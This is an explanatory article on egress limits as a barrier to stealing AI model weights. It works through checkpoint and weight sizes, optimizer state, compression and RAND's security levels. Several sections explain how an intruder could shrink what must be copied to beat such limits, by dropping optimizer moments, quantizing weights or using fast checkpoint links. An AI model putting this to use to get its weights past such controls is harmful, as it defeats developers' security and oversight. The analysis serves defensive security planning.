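# Checkpoint size and egress limits as a barrier to stealing AI model weights

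## Model weights, training checkpoints and outbound traffic

Egress limiting caps how much data can leave a computer system. Companies that train large artificial intelligence (AI) models can use it to protect a model's weights, the numbers the model acquired in training. The weights are the most valuable file such a company owns, since anyone with a copy can run the model. For an advanced model, they fill hundreds of gigabytes to several terabytes, so if the systems that hold them can send data out only very slowly, an intruder may need months or years to steal a copy. Security researchers have proposed such limits since at least 2024, and they disagree about how well the limits would work.

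### What a thief gains from the weights

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, generates text through a long series of calculations. Software splits the user's text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It then multiplies and adds those numbers through many layers, using factors called weights, or parameters. The last layer produces a score for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next token. Engineers call this process inference. The architecture is the plan of the calculation, including how many layers there are and how they connect, and a modest amount of code can describe it. The weights contain what the model has learned about subjects such as grammar and chemistry.

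Training produces the weights, and it is expensive. The training program first sets the weights to random numbers. It then has the model predict the next token in a piece of text, measures the error, and shifts every weight slightly to reduce it, repeating these steps over trillions of tokens. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

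Using finished weights costs very little compared with training a model. Besides the weights, RAND lists only two things a thief needs, computing power for inference and the model's architecture, which the thief might infer from the structure of the weights. Inference cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens when RAND wrote, and at that price GPT-4's reported training bill would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. The largest models need servers full of specialised chips, because the weights have to fit in memory, and someone who knows how to set them up. These are minor obstacles for a well-funded group.

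A thief also escapes the developer's safeguards. Most customers use a frontier model (one at or near the most advanced level of its time) through an application programming interface (API), sending requests to the developer's servers and getting answers back. The developer can monitor those requests and close the accounts of people who misuse the model, and it trains the model to refuse some requests. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study, explained in an interview published by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, why these safeguards fail after a theft. The developer cannot monitor a copy that runs on someone else's servers, and the thief can remove the refusals by fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on examples the thief chooses. The developer also cannot recall a stolen copy. RAND counted at least one case before mid-2024, and arguably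 two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

### Checkpoints

Training a frontier model occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, and during that time some chips fail and some software crashes. The state of the run is held in working memory, which loses its contents when a machine stops, so the training program saves a full copy of that state, called a checkpoint, to permanent storage at regular intervals. After a crash, engineers restart from the latest checkpoint, so a program that saves every hour loses at most about an hour of work. Engineers also return to an older checkpoint when a run has gone wrong in a subtler way, such as when the error starts to climb and does not come back down.

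A training checkpoint contains the model's weights and the state of the optimizer, the part of the training program that decides how far to move each weight. The widely used optimizer Adam stores two running averages for every parameter, and training cannot resume properly without them. Saving this state makes a checkpoint several times larger than the weights alone. A thief who only wants to run the model does not need the optimizer state, so they can copy much less data than the full checkpoint. Engineers sometimes also call a file of weights alone a checkpoint.

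### Bits, bytes and number formats

A bit is a single 0 or 1, and a byte is eight bits. A gigabyte (GB) is a billion bytes, and a terabyte (TB) is a trillion bytes. Engineers usually give file sizes in bytes and network speeds in bits per second, so a line that carries 8 megabits per second moves 1 megabyte per second.

The size of a weight file depends on how many parameters the model has and how many bits are used to store each one. Computers store most weights in floating-point formats, a binary form of scientific notation with a sign, an exponent and some digits. FP32 uses 32 bits, 23 of them for the digits, which gives about seven significant decimal figures. BF16 has the same eight exponent bits but only seven bits for the digits, so it covers the same range of magnitudes with two or three significant figures. FP8 uses eight bits in total. A 4-bit format can represent only 16 values,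 and software normally stores a shared scale for each small group of weights so that the 16 steps fit the numbers in that group. Quantization means storing weights in fewer bits than before, at some loss of precision. Training needs relatively high precision because each update to a weight is tiny, while inference works with much coarser numbers.

A model with 1 trillion parameters makes the arithmetic easy, and later calculations return to it. Its size in bytes is 1 trillion times the bits per parameter, divided by eight:

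| Format | Bits per parameter | Weights of a 1-trillion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 32 | 4 TB |
| BF16 | 16 | 2 TB |
| FP8 | 8 | 1 TB |
| 4-bit | 4 | 0.5 TB |

The example model's weights take 2 TB in BF16, the common format for finished models, and 0.5 TB when quantized to 4 bits. A training checkpoint takes 12 TB if it stores the weights (4 TB) and both of Adam's running averages (8 TB in total) in FP32.

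### Two ways to limit outbound data

Egress is data that leaves a system. A defender can limit how much leaves per second or in total. With a rate limit of 1 megabyte per second, sending out the 2 TB of BF16 weights would take about 23 days, even if the intruder had the whole line to himself. If the system instead has a total output budget of 100 GB and stops sending data when it reaches that amount, 95 percent of the weights stay inside however long the intruder waits.

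An egress budget that renews behaves like a slow rate limit that permits bursts. A system allowed a fresh 100 GB every month, for example, would let out a 2 TB checkpoint in 20 months. The two are enforced differently, though. A cable that physically cannot go faster can enforce a rate limit by itself, whereas a budget needs a counter that the intruder cannot reset.

Delay helps more against some thieves than others. Rodriguez asked Nevo whether newer models would soon make stolen weights worthless, and Nevo said it depends on what the thief wants. A country that steals a model to catch up economically gains less with each month that passes, though Nevo thought such a theft could still put it years ahead of where it would otherwise be. A model that can help someone do terrible harm can still do so after its developer has released a better one, so a rate limit helps against that danger mainly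 by giving the defender time to find and remove the intruder.

### Why size matters for weights and for few other secrets

Limits like these would not protect most secrets, because most secrets are small. A password takes up a few bytes, and RAND points out that an engineer can memorize a model's architecture and leave with it. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that the techniques and design know-how developers use to build models have no natural "size defense". A brief conversation or a glimpse of someone's screen can be enough to reveal a technique.

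*Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, starts from the observation that model weights are extremely large, unlike the emails or source code that defenders usually have to protect. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing the output of language models, points out that if only 10 GB leaves a data center, an adversary cannot have stolen more than 10 GB, whatever the method. For the trillion-parameter model, 10 GB is 0.5 percent of the BF16 weights and 2 percent of the 4-bit version.

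An egress limit caps outbound traffic at the network boundary, so it can hold even if an intruder controls every server behind it. Most other security measures try to keep intruders out and fail once one gets in. For this reason, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft standard, calls for a physical cap on bandwidth around the machines that hold weights, meant to stop the weights from leaving when other measures have failed. Security experts are divided on such limits. RAND interviewed 32 specialists and reports a "heated debate", in which some called rate limits on output an incredibly useful tool that need not hamper legitimate work, and others thought them both ineffective and severely harmful to that work.

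How strong a limit has to be depends on who is trying to get past it. RAND defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attacker each should stop. An SL1 system can likely thwart amateurs, roughly one person working for several days with up to $1,000. SL2 covers a capable professional who spends several weeks and up to $10,000. SL3 covers criminal groups with about ten experts, several months and up to $1 million, as well as insiders such as disgruntled employees. SL4 is for the standard operations of leading state hacking units, on the scale of 100 people, a year and $10 million. SL5 is for the top-priority operations of the most capable states, with 1,000 people, years of work and up to $1 billion, and RAND claims only that an SL5 system could plausibly thwart most of them.

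RAND's benchmark for SL4 includes hardware-enforced limits on output rate, so at that level the limits must withstand an intruder with state resources. Whether they can depends on five assumptions.

1. The stolen object is large. RAND takes this as an assumption: frontier models need terabytes of storage and will need more. Developers of the leading commercial models seldom publish their sizes, and RAND's figure for GPT-4 goes back to an estimate in a 2023 interview with an engineer at another company.

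2. Compression cannot shrink it much. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* relies on this when it calls weights generally harder to compress than text. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) contests the premise, as its title indicates, although the paper also ranks strict upload limits among the most straightforward and effective defenses.

3. The permitted outflow is small. A group of machines that only trains a model may have little to send out. A model with paying customers has to send them answers all day, and RAND assumes that most frontier models must stay reachable online. Redwood's 2024 proposal therefore turns on how the total volume of those answers compares with the size of the weights.

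4. An intruder can use only part of that outflow. Most of the traffic already carries something that somebody is waiting for, and an intruder who displaced much of it would degrade the service and draw attention. Redwood Research thinks that attackers could probably not turn most of the outgoing bits to their own use. That is a judgement about intruders nobody has yet observed, and a cautious defender would allow for a larger share.

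5. Nothing leaves by another route. A cap on a cable has no effect on a storage drive in somebody's pocket, or on a second copy of the weights that a researcher has left on a less protected server. Even the draft SL5 standard needs a physical route for the developer's own use. Thiergart and colleagues would require staff to move data on encrypted physical media whenever a transfer is too big for the capped line, and someone then has to guard those media.

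Each of the first four premises can be wrong by degrees, and the errors multiply. If a thief can shrink the weights to a quarter of their assumed size and use twice the assumed share of the traffic, the theft takes an eighth of the time the defender calculated, so three years become four and a half months. If the fifth premise fails, the calculation no longer applies, because a thief who can walk out with a drive does not need the network. The following sections test these premises, starting with the size of the stolen files.

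## What a training checkpoint contains and how large it is

When a developer trains with Adam and saves everything in 32 bits, the optimizer state takes up two thirds of the checkpoint because Adam keeps two running averages for each weight.

### Adam's two running averages

To decide how far to shift each weight, the training program calculates a gradient, which measures how steeply the error rises or falls as that weight changes. The simplest method, gradient descent, moves each weight downhill by a distance proportional to its gradient. The program works from one batch of text at a time, so the gradients are noisy, and their typical size differs widely from weight to weight. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, proposed an algorithm that deals with both problems by keeping two running averages per parameter:

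$$g_t = \nabla_\theta f_t(\theta_{t-1})$$

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t$$

$$v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2$$

$$\hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}$$

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha\, \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}$$

θ is all the model's parameters, *t* counts the training steps, and *f* is the error on the current batch. The first moment *m* is a running average of the gradients *g*, and the second moment *v* is a running average of their squares. Both start at zero, which makes them too small in the early steps, and the fourth line corrects for that. The learning rate α sets the size of the steps, and ε is a tiny constant to prevent division by zero. Kingma and Ba suggested 0.9 for β₁, 0.999 for β₂ and 0.001 for α. Every operation applies to each parameter separately, so *m* and *v* each contain exactly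 as many numbers as θ.

The last line shows why each parameter needs its own pair of averages. Suppose one weight's gradient stays around 0.01 and another's around 0.0001. Plain gradient descent would move the first weight a hundred times as far. Adam divides each average gradient by that weight's own typical gradient size, so both weights move by about α. If a weight's gradient keeps changing sign, the positive and negative values cancel in *m* but their squares add up in *v*, so the weight barely moves. A single average shared by many weights would blur these differences. Some optimizers share averages to save memory, but their training may converge less reliably.

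The program cannot work the averages out again from the weights. It discards each gradient after using it, and *v* depends on all the past ones:

$$v_t = (1-\beta_2)\sum_{i=1}^{t}\beta_2^{\,t-i} g_i^2$$

With β₂ at 0.999, a gradient from a thousand steps ago still counts 37 percent as much toward *v* as the newest one. To rebuild *v*, the program would have to repeat several thousand steps, starting from old weights it has since overwritten.

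Resuming a run without the averages would disturb it. With *m*, *v* and *t* all reset to zero, the corrected first moment after one step is *g*, and the square root of the corrected second moment is the absolute value of *g*. Their ratio is 1 or −1, so every weight moves by the full α, up or down according to one noisy batch. Late in training the ratio is typically much closer to zero, as Kingma and Ba noted, so the steps are smaller. Restoring the step counter but not the averages would be worse, because the program would skip the correction for starting at zero, and each weight would move by about 3.2 times α.

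Kingma and Ba described Adam as having "little memory requirements", which was fair for the networks of 2014. Most developers of large language models now use a variant, AdamW, which also shrinks every weight slightly at each step to keep the weights from growing too large. AdamW stores the same two averages as Adam, so the checkpoint is the same size.

### Counting the bytes

Developers train large models in mixed precision. The chips do most of the multiplication with 16-bit weights, which is faster and takes less memory, while the optimizer updates a separate 32-bit (FP32) copy called the master weights. After each update, the program converts the master weights to 16 bits for the next step.

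The optimizer needs an FP32 master copy of the weights because BF16 would lose small updates. Near 0.01, neighbouring BF16 values are about 0.00006 apart, so adding 0.00001 to a weight of 0.01 would round back to the old value, no matter how many times the optimizer repeated the update. FP32 values near 0.01 are about a billionth apart, so small updates add up.

*ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) reports the memory this arrangement takes. For each parameter, the chips hold 2 bytes for the 16-bit weight, 2 bytes for the gradient, and 4 bytes each for the master weight, the first moment and the second moment. That makes 16 bytes per parameter, or about 16 TB for a model with 1 trillion parameters. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, needs at least 24 GB, of which the 16-bit weights take 3 GB. Training it on 32 text sequences at once takes about 60 GB more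 for activations, the intermediate results of the calculation.

The saved file is smaller than the memory in use. Between two steps the program no longer needs the activations or the gradients, since it will calculate new ones from the next batch. It needs the master weights and the two moments:

| Part of the checkpoint | Bytes per parameter | Trillion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Master weights in FP32 | 4 | 4 TB |
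| First moment in FP32 | 4 | 4 TB |
| Second moment in FP32 | 4 | 4 TB |
| **Total** | **12** | **12 TB** |
| BF16 copy of the weights, if saved | 2 | 2 TB |
| **Total with the BF16 copy** | **14** | **14 TB** |

The BF16 weights take 2 bytes per parameter, so the full checkpoint is six times as large as those weights alone, or seven times if it includes the BF16 copy. Some training software saves that copy even though anyone with the master weights can produce it by rounding. *ZeRO-Offload* (2021), a paper on training with limited memory, describes keeping both the master weights and the BF16 copy in memory as common practice.

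A checkpoint also stores the step counter, the current learning rate and its schedule, the position in the training data, and the state of the random number generators, so that a resumed run continues as if it had not been interrupted. These items take up almost no space. Adam's counter *t* is a single number for the whole model. Even if each of 10,000 chips saved 10 kilobytes of random state, the total would be 100 megabytes, less than a thousandth of one percent of 12 TB.

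### BLOOM's checkpoint, with and without the optimizer

Companies that release open models usually publish only the weights, which makes calculations of checkpoint size hard to verify from outside. One exception is BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters. BigScience, a research collaboration, trained it on a French public supercomputer between March and July 2022. After the release, a user asked on the model's discussion page for the original optimizer state to continue training the model. According to the thread, *Finetuning BLOOM 175-B*, a team member then uploaded the full checkpoint from step 95,000.

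BLOOM's software saved the BF16 copy of the weights, so a checkpoint should take 14 bytes per parameter, or 2.46 TB for 176 billion parameters. The file listing of BigScience's *bloom-optimizer-states* shows 2.51 TB, about 2 percent more. The BF16 weights alone should take 352 GB, which is also the figure in the discussion thread *How large is Bloom exactly to load all the checkpoints*. The listed size is 7.1 times that.

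Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* gives different figures for the same files, 2.3 TB for each checkpoint and 329 GB for the BF16 weights. These would be consistent with the other figures if they are in binary units, in which a "gigabyte" is 2³⁰ bytes, about 7 percent more than a billion, and a "terabyte" is 2⁴⁰ bytes, about 10 percent more than a trillion. Comparing a weight file with an egress limit requires checking which unit each figure uses, because a 10 percent error in size causes a 10 percent error in the estimated transfer time.

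The extra 50 GB or so is far too much for random seeds and counters, and probably comes from a second copy of BLOOM's embedding table, which turns each token into a list of numbers. The engineers divided the model among groups of chips so that the first and last groups each handled the embedding. The table has 3.6 billion parameters and took 7.2 GB in BF16. The published weights have room for only one copy, since 70 layers of 4.9 GB plus one table come to 350 GB. A second copy in the checkpoint, at 14 bytes per parameter, would add 50 GB. The extra space therefore most likely holds more weights and moments.

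BLOOM's checkpoint dates from 2022, and it tests the arithmetic for only one combination of optimizer and number format. Developers have since changed both.

### What raises and lowers the ratio

The ratio of checkpoint size to weight size rises when a developer releases or runs the model in a lower-precision format, because the weight file shrinks while the checkpoint stays the same size. A 12 TB checkpoint is 12 times as large as 1 TB of FP8 weights and 24 times as large as the same weights in a 4-bit format. Lower precision can reduce accuracy, but several developers now publish their models in these formats.

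The ratio falls when the optimizer needs less state. The most important recent example is Muon, which Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024. Muon treats each matrix of weights as a unit, whereas Adam treats each weight separately. For each matrix, Muon keeps a running total of past gradients, called the momentum. At each step, it uses a few rounds of matrix multiplication to adjust the momentum so that the update is about equally strong in every direction. This achieves much of the evening-out that Adam gets from the second moment, so Muon doesn't need one.

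Muon's momentum is as large as the weight matrix (*Memory-Efficient Subspace Optimization with Residual Correction*, 2026). In FP32 it takes 4 bytes per parameter, half as much as Adam's state. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) also reports this saving. Adding the FP32 master weights brings the checkpoint to 8 bytes per parameter, or 8 TB for the trillion-parameter model, four times the size of the BF16 weights.

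Muon does not cover the whole model. *Motif 3* (2026) reports using it for the weight matrices and AdamW for the embeddings, the output projection (the last layer, which scores the possible next tokens) and parameters stored as simple lists. *MeqMuon* (2026) describes the same division as part of the method. The second moments that AdamW stores for these parameters add little to the checkpoint of a very large model. For example, an embedding table with the dimensions of one of the largest open models, 160,000 tokens with 7,168 numbers each, has about 1.1 billion parameters. If the output projection is just as large, the second moments for both take about 9 GB.

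It is hard to tell from outside how widely the leading developers use Muon. *Effective Quantization of Muon Optimizer States* (September 2025) still called AdamW the de facto standard for language models. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, has used Muon successfully at the scale of 1 trillion parameters. According to *Dion3* (2026), which proposes a more flexible successor, this success depended on a fortunate match between the model's architecture, the training software and how Moonshot divided the work among its chips. A developer with a different setup may therefore have good reasons to stay with AdamW and its larger checkpoints.

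Developers can also compress the optimizer state. An 8-bit version of Adam from 2021 stores each moment in 1 byte instead of 4, which cuts the optimizer's memory to about a quarter and the checkpoint to 6 bytes per parameter. Similar compression of Muon's momentum would leave 5 bytes. Other methods keep only a low-rank approximation of the momentum, stored as two thin matrices that are multiplied together, but the savings can be unreliable. GUM, a Muon variant of this type, randomly picks some layers in each period for full-size updates. *Memory-Efficient Subspace Optimization with Residual Correction* notes that GUM may pick every layer at once, which would save no memory.

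The table below gives the checkpoint size of the trillion-parameter model for each combination. None of these checkpoints includes a redundant BF16 copy of the weights.

| Optimizer state saved with FP32 master weights | Checkpoint | Ratio to BF16 weights (2 TB) | Ratio to FP8 weights (1 TB) | Ratio to 4-bit weights (0.5 TB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, both moments in FP32 | 12 TB | 6 | 12 | 24 |
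| Muon, momentum in FP32 | 8 TB | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Adam, both moments in 8 bits | 6 TB | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| Muon, momentum in 8 bits | 5 TB | 2.5 | 5 | 10 |

A checkpoint that includes FP32 master weights is at least twice as large as the BF16 weights, no matter how well the optimizer state is compressed.

Many techniques that engineers describe as saving memory do not shrink the checkpoint. Rajbhandari and colleagues' method divides the optimizer state among the chips so that no chip has to hold all of it, and *Motif 3* reports moving Muon's momentum from the chips' fast memory to the servers' ordinary memory. In both cases the program still has to save every number. Because the state is divided among chips, a large checkpoint normally consists of many separate files, each with a slice of the state.

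### File sizes of the largest open-weight models

Moonshot AI released the open-weight model Kimi K2 in July 2025. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2* (2025) lists it at 1 trillion parameters, the same size as the example model. The label on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2-Base* gives the format as FP8, so the weights take about 1 TB. If Moonshot trained the model with Muon and kept everything in FP32, each full checkpoint would have taken about 8 TB.

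Its successor, Kimi K3, is nearly three times as large, with 2.8 trillion parameters according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July 2026 and called K3 the first open model in the 3-trillion-parameter class (Lv, 2026). The files take up 1.56 TB according to Willison (2026), or about 4.5 bits per parameter. Their format, MXFP4, averages 4.25 bits because it stores 4-bit weights in groups of 32 that share an 8-bit scale. The files may be slightly larger than that because Moonshot left some parts of the model in higher precision.

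Mistral AI's *Mistral-Large-3-675B-Instruct-2512*, from December 2025, has 675 billion parameters and is available in BF16 (1.35 TB), FP8 (0.68 TB) and a 4-bit format (a little over 0.34 TB). Mistral released the weights of its successor, Mistral Large 4, on 29 October 2026, and news.at's *Mistral Large 4* gives its size as about 1 trillion parameters. According to Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique*, Mistral had announced before the release that there would be FP8 and 4-bit versions for four to eight Nvidia B200 or B300 chips. This is consistent with the model's size, since eight B200 chips have roughly 1.5 TB of memory in total, enough for 1 TB of FP8 weights but not for 2 TB of BF16 weights.

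| Model | Weights released | Parameters | Format | Size of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 2022 | 176 billion | BF16 | 0.35 TB |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | FP8 | about 1 TB (calculated) |
| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | 675 billion | FP8 | about 0.68 TB (calculated) |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | MXFP4 | 1.56 TB (as published) |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | about 1 trillion | FP8 | about 1 TB (calculated) |

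Kimi K3 and Mistral Large 4 are mixture-of-experts models, which contain many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. Mistral Large 4 uses four of its 128 experts plus a shared one, for a total of about 52 billion active parameters including the rest of the network. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters. The number of active parameters determines how much calculation each token takes, but the file has to contain every expert because different tokens need different ones. A developer can therefore make the weights much larger without making the model much slower to run, which helps a defender who relies on file size to make theft harder.

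The move to coarser number formats hurts the defender because it makes the weights smaller. Kimi K3 has 2.8 times as many parameters as Kimi K2, but its published weights take only about 1.5 times as much space. RAND assumed that frontier models would need more and more storage, and the open models have, though their files have grown much more slowly than their parameter counts. Moonshot may hold larger versions on its own systems, because it started to train Kimi K3 for the 4-bit format only in the last phase, after the main training run. At 12 bytes per parameter, a checkpoint of a model that size would fill about 34 TB, or 22 TB with the Muon optimizer.

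### Who discloses parameter counts

Moonshot AI and Mistral publish the parameter counts of their largest models, and anyone can count a model's parameters once its weights are released. A chart in *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* lists 1.6 trillion parameters for the largest model from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the counts for their flagship models. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size from its 2023 technical report, citing competition and safety.

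Kimi K3 scores only slightly below OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on many tests, but this is weak evidence that those models are about as large, because scores evidently depend on much besides size. Mistral Large 4 has roughly a third of Kimi K3's parameters, and according to Journal du Net it scores higher than Kimi K3 on a benchmark of legal work and lower on one of software development.

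Secrecy about parameter counts mainly hampers outsiders, who can only estimate how long an egress limit would delay the theft of a closed model. The developer knows the exact size, format and location of its own copies of the model. These details matter because a limit designed around a 12 TB checkpoint gives far less protection if a 0.5 TB version of the same model sits on the servers that answer customers.

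## How much of a checkpoint a thief needs

A thief who breaks into a training cluster may find only the full 12 TB checkpoint, but they can leave most of it behind. The weights are enough to run the model or fine-tune it, and the optimizer state makes only a small difference to continuing its pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text.

### Running and fine-tuning the model

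A thief needs only the weights and the architecture to run a model, because inference doesn't use gradients or their running averages. If the checkpoint stores the weights only as FP32 master weights, the thief can round them to BF16 without losing quality, because the chips calculated with the same rounded weights during training.

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it needs an optimizer, but the optimizer can start with both of its averages at zero. People who adapt open-weight models usually have to start this way. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) notes that developers rarely publish optimizer states.

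This also works for very large models. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company, which makes a programming tool, adapted Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's open-weight model with 1.04 trillion parameters. Cursor first trained it further with AdamW on a large collection of mostly code. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts coding tasks and training reinforces whatever led to success. Moonshot has trained models of this size with Muon, which keeps no second moments, so Cursor's AdamW probably had to start without them. The finished model scored 73.7 on SWE-bench Multilingual, a test of software engineering, and Cursor considers that score comparable to those of state-of-the-art systems.

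Adam's old averages can even slow learning when the training task changes. *Resetting the Optimizer in Deep RL* (2023) reports that resetting Adam often improved a program learning to play 12 Atari games. Without the reset, the program could waste many updates unlearning averages from an earlier stage of training.

### Continuing the pretraining run

The optimizer state should matter most to a thief who wants to resume the developer's pretraining run. Few thieves could afford the computing power to do that, so the main concern is rival developers and states.

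Without the saved averages, Adam's first steps are too large. *Memory-Efficient LLM Training with Dynamic Sparsity* (2026) examines a related case, a training method that removes some weights and later regrows them. The regrown weights have no averages, but Adam's step counter is already high. The paper suggests that the resulting oversized steps may explain why the loss (the prediction error that training reduces) rises briefly before gradually recovering. A thief can avoid most of this problem by also resetting the step counter and raising the learning rate slowly from near zero.

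The saved averages would soon have decayed anyway. Developers of language models often set β₂ lower than the 0.999 that Kingma and Ba suggested, for example at 0.95. At that setting, only 0.6 percent of the old second moment is left after 100 steps.

*Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* compares continued training with and without the optimizer state. The researchers first trained a model with 405 million parameters on 300 billion tokens from one text collection, then continued on 40 billion tokens from another. The two loss curves differed slightly at first and ended at about the same level, and the paper attributes the remaining difference to chance.

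They dropped the state in all their other experiments, which used models of up to 10 billion parameters. The 10-billion-parameter model trained on the two collections in sequence, with a little of the old text mixed into the new, and reached an average loss of 1.89. A model of the same size that trained on both collections together from the start reached 1.87. The order of the data also affects this gap, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dropping the state.

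The learning rate caused more trouble in these experiments. Developers usually lower it toward the end of pretraining, and anyone who continues the run has to raise it again for the model to learn much from new text. When the researchers did this with text from the original collection, the loss rose by as much as 0.2, depending on how high they set the rate, and was slow to recover. They suggest continuing from a checkpoint saved before the final reduction. Weights from that point may therefore be more useful to a thief than the optimizer state, and they take up no more space than the final weights.

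In *Understanding Quantization of Optimizer States in LLM Pre-training*, Topollai and Choromanska (2026) trained a 100-million-parameter model for 20,000 steps and set both of Adam's moments to zero every 1,000 steps. The final loss was 3.161, compared with 3.155 without resets. The loss was only 0.2 percent higher after about 20 resets, and a thief would need only one. *SPAM* (2025) even recommends regular resets, each followed by 150 warm-up steps, to clear the after-effects of abnormally large gradients.

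Topollai and Choromanska also stored the moments in coarser formats throughout training:

| Format of the moments | Optimizer memory saved | Loss with ordinary rounding | Loss with stochastic rounding and resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 0% | 3.155 | 3.161 (resets only) |
| BF16 | 50% | 3.181 | 3.155 |
| FP8 | 75% | 3.193 | 3.155 |
| FP4 | 87.5% | 3.199 | 3.160 |

Ordinary rounding does the same kind of damage as it would with BF16 master weights, because small changes round back to the old value. With β₂ at 0.999, it erases about 95 percent of the updates to a second moment in BF16. Stochastic rounding preserves small changes on average by sometimes rounding to the farther neighbour, with a probability that depends on the distance. A thief would have an easier time, since they could round the moments only once, for the transfer, and continue training in FP32. In FP4, both moments of the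 trillion-parameter model would take 1 TB instead of 8 TB.

The models in the controlled comparisons were thousands of times smaller than a frontier model, and losing the optimizer state may do more harm in large training runs. Still, Cursor's result suggests that a trillion-parameter model can train well without its original optimizer state.

### Compressing whole checkpoints

Developers shrink checkpoints because they are slow to write and expensive to store. Their methods show how little data a thief would have to copy to steal a complete checkpoint.

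Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) achieved some of the highest compression ratios in *ExCP*. Their software stores the weights as differences from the previous checkpoint, discards the least important differences and optimizer moments, quantizes the rest to 4 bits, and compresses the result with an ordinary program. The checkpoint of a 410-million-parameter model shrank from 4.53 GB to 0.06 GB, about 70 times smaller, while the model's average score on six tests fell only from 43.1 to 42.9. A 7-billion-parameter model's checkpoint shrank from 98.6 GB to 4.1 GB, 24 times smaller.

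At the same number of bytes per parameter, a compressed checkpoint of the trillion-parameter model would take about 0.6 TB, slightly more than the 4-bit weights. It is useless by itself because it contains only changes to the weights. A thief would also need either the full weights from the previous checkpoint or the random starting weights and every compressed checkpoint since. A hundred compressed checkpoints would total nearly 60 TB.

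Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) warn in *BitSnap* that aggressive pruning of this kind makes the loss jump when training resumes, and that recovery takes hundreds or thousands of steps. Li and colleagues report only a small increase in loss in their own runs. A thief who had this problem would need more computing time but would not have to copy any more data.

Peng and colleagues tested their own, gentler method on models of up to 7 billion parameters. It halves the size of the optimizer state, in which they include the master weights. It also saves the BF16 weights as differences from the last full copy, which makes them up to 16 times smaller when almost nothing has changed. The method would reduce a 14 TB checkpoint of the trillion-parameter model to about 6 TB. They reported that resuming training of a small model from a compressed optimizer state affected the loss by about 4.5 percent.

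In *Guarded Compression of Adam Optimizer State with Shared-Gradient Bounds*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) store each parameter's moments in 8 bits, then calculate whether Adam's next step could differ from the original by more than 1 percent of the learning rate for any gradient in the permitted range. If it could, they keep that parameter's moments in FP32. Ordinary 8-bit storage failed this standard for 2,469 of a million parameters, with errors of up to 12.9 percent.

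The checked version made the moments about 70 percent smaller and whole checkpoints about half as large. After 100 further steps, the loss of the largest model tested, a 125-million-parameter language model, differed from the uncompressed run's by less than 0.0002 on average. The same saving would shrink the trillion-parameter model's moments to 2.4 TB, which with 4 TB of master weights would total 6.4 TB.

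### What the optimizer state adds to the barrier

The optimizer state multiplies the amount of data a thief must copy by six or seven only if the thief has to take whole checkpoints. This applies, for example, to someone who can copy a storage drive or a backup but cannot run software to read it. Compression like that of Zhang and colleagues would reduce the factor to about three.

Most intruders who reach the weights over a network can also run a short program that loads the weights and skips the optimizer's moments, because the checkpoint stores them as separate, labelled arrays. The optimizer state therefore adds almost no protection against these intruders. If an egress limit would make a 12 TB checkpoint take six years to copy out, the 2 TB of BF16 weights would take one year.

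A defender can encrypt each checkpoint as a single block, so that a thief who reaches only the storage cannot tell the weights from the optimizer moments. This does not stop an intruder who controls the training machines, which need the key to resume a run.

### Links that carry checkpoints

Large checkpoints can also help a thief, because a link that regularly carries them has to be fast. Sending one 12 TB checkpoint an hour takes about 27 gigabits per second, and at that speed the 0.5 TB of 4-bit weights would pass in two and a half minutes. In general, the weights need the same fraction of the interval between checkpoints as they take up of the checkpoint's size:

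| One 12 TB checkpoint every | Speed needed | Time for 2 TB of BF16 weights | Time for 0.5 TB of 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| hour | 27 Gbit/s | 10 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| day | 1.1 Gbit/s | 4 hours | 1 hour |
| week | 0.16 Gbit/s | 28 hours | 7 hours |

These times assume that the intruder can use the whole link, but even with 1 percent of the hourly link they could send the 4-bit weights in about four hours. Compressing the checkpoints to 6.4 TB would let the defender use a slower link, but an intruder using all of it could send the 4-bit weights in under five minutes.

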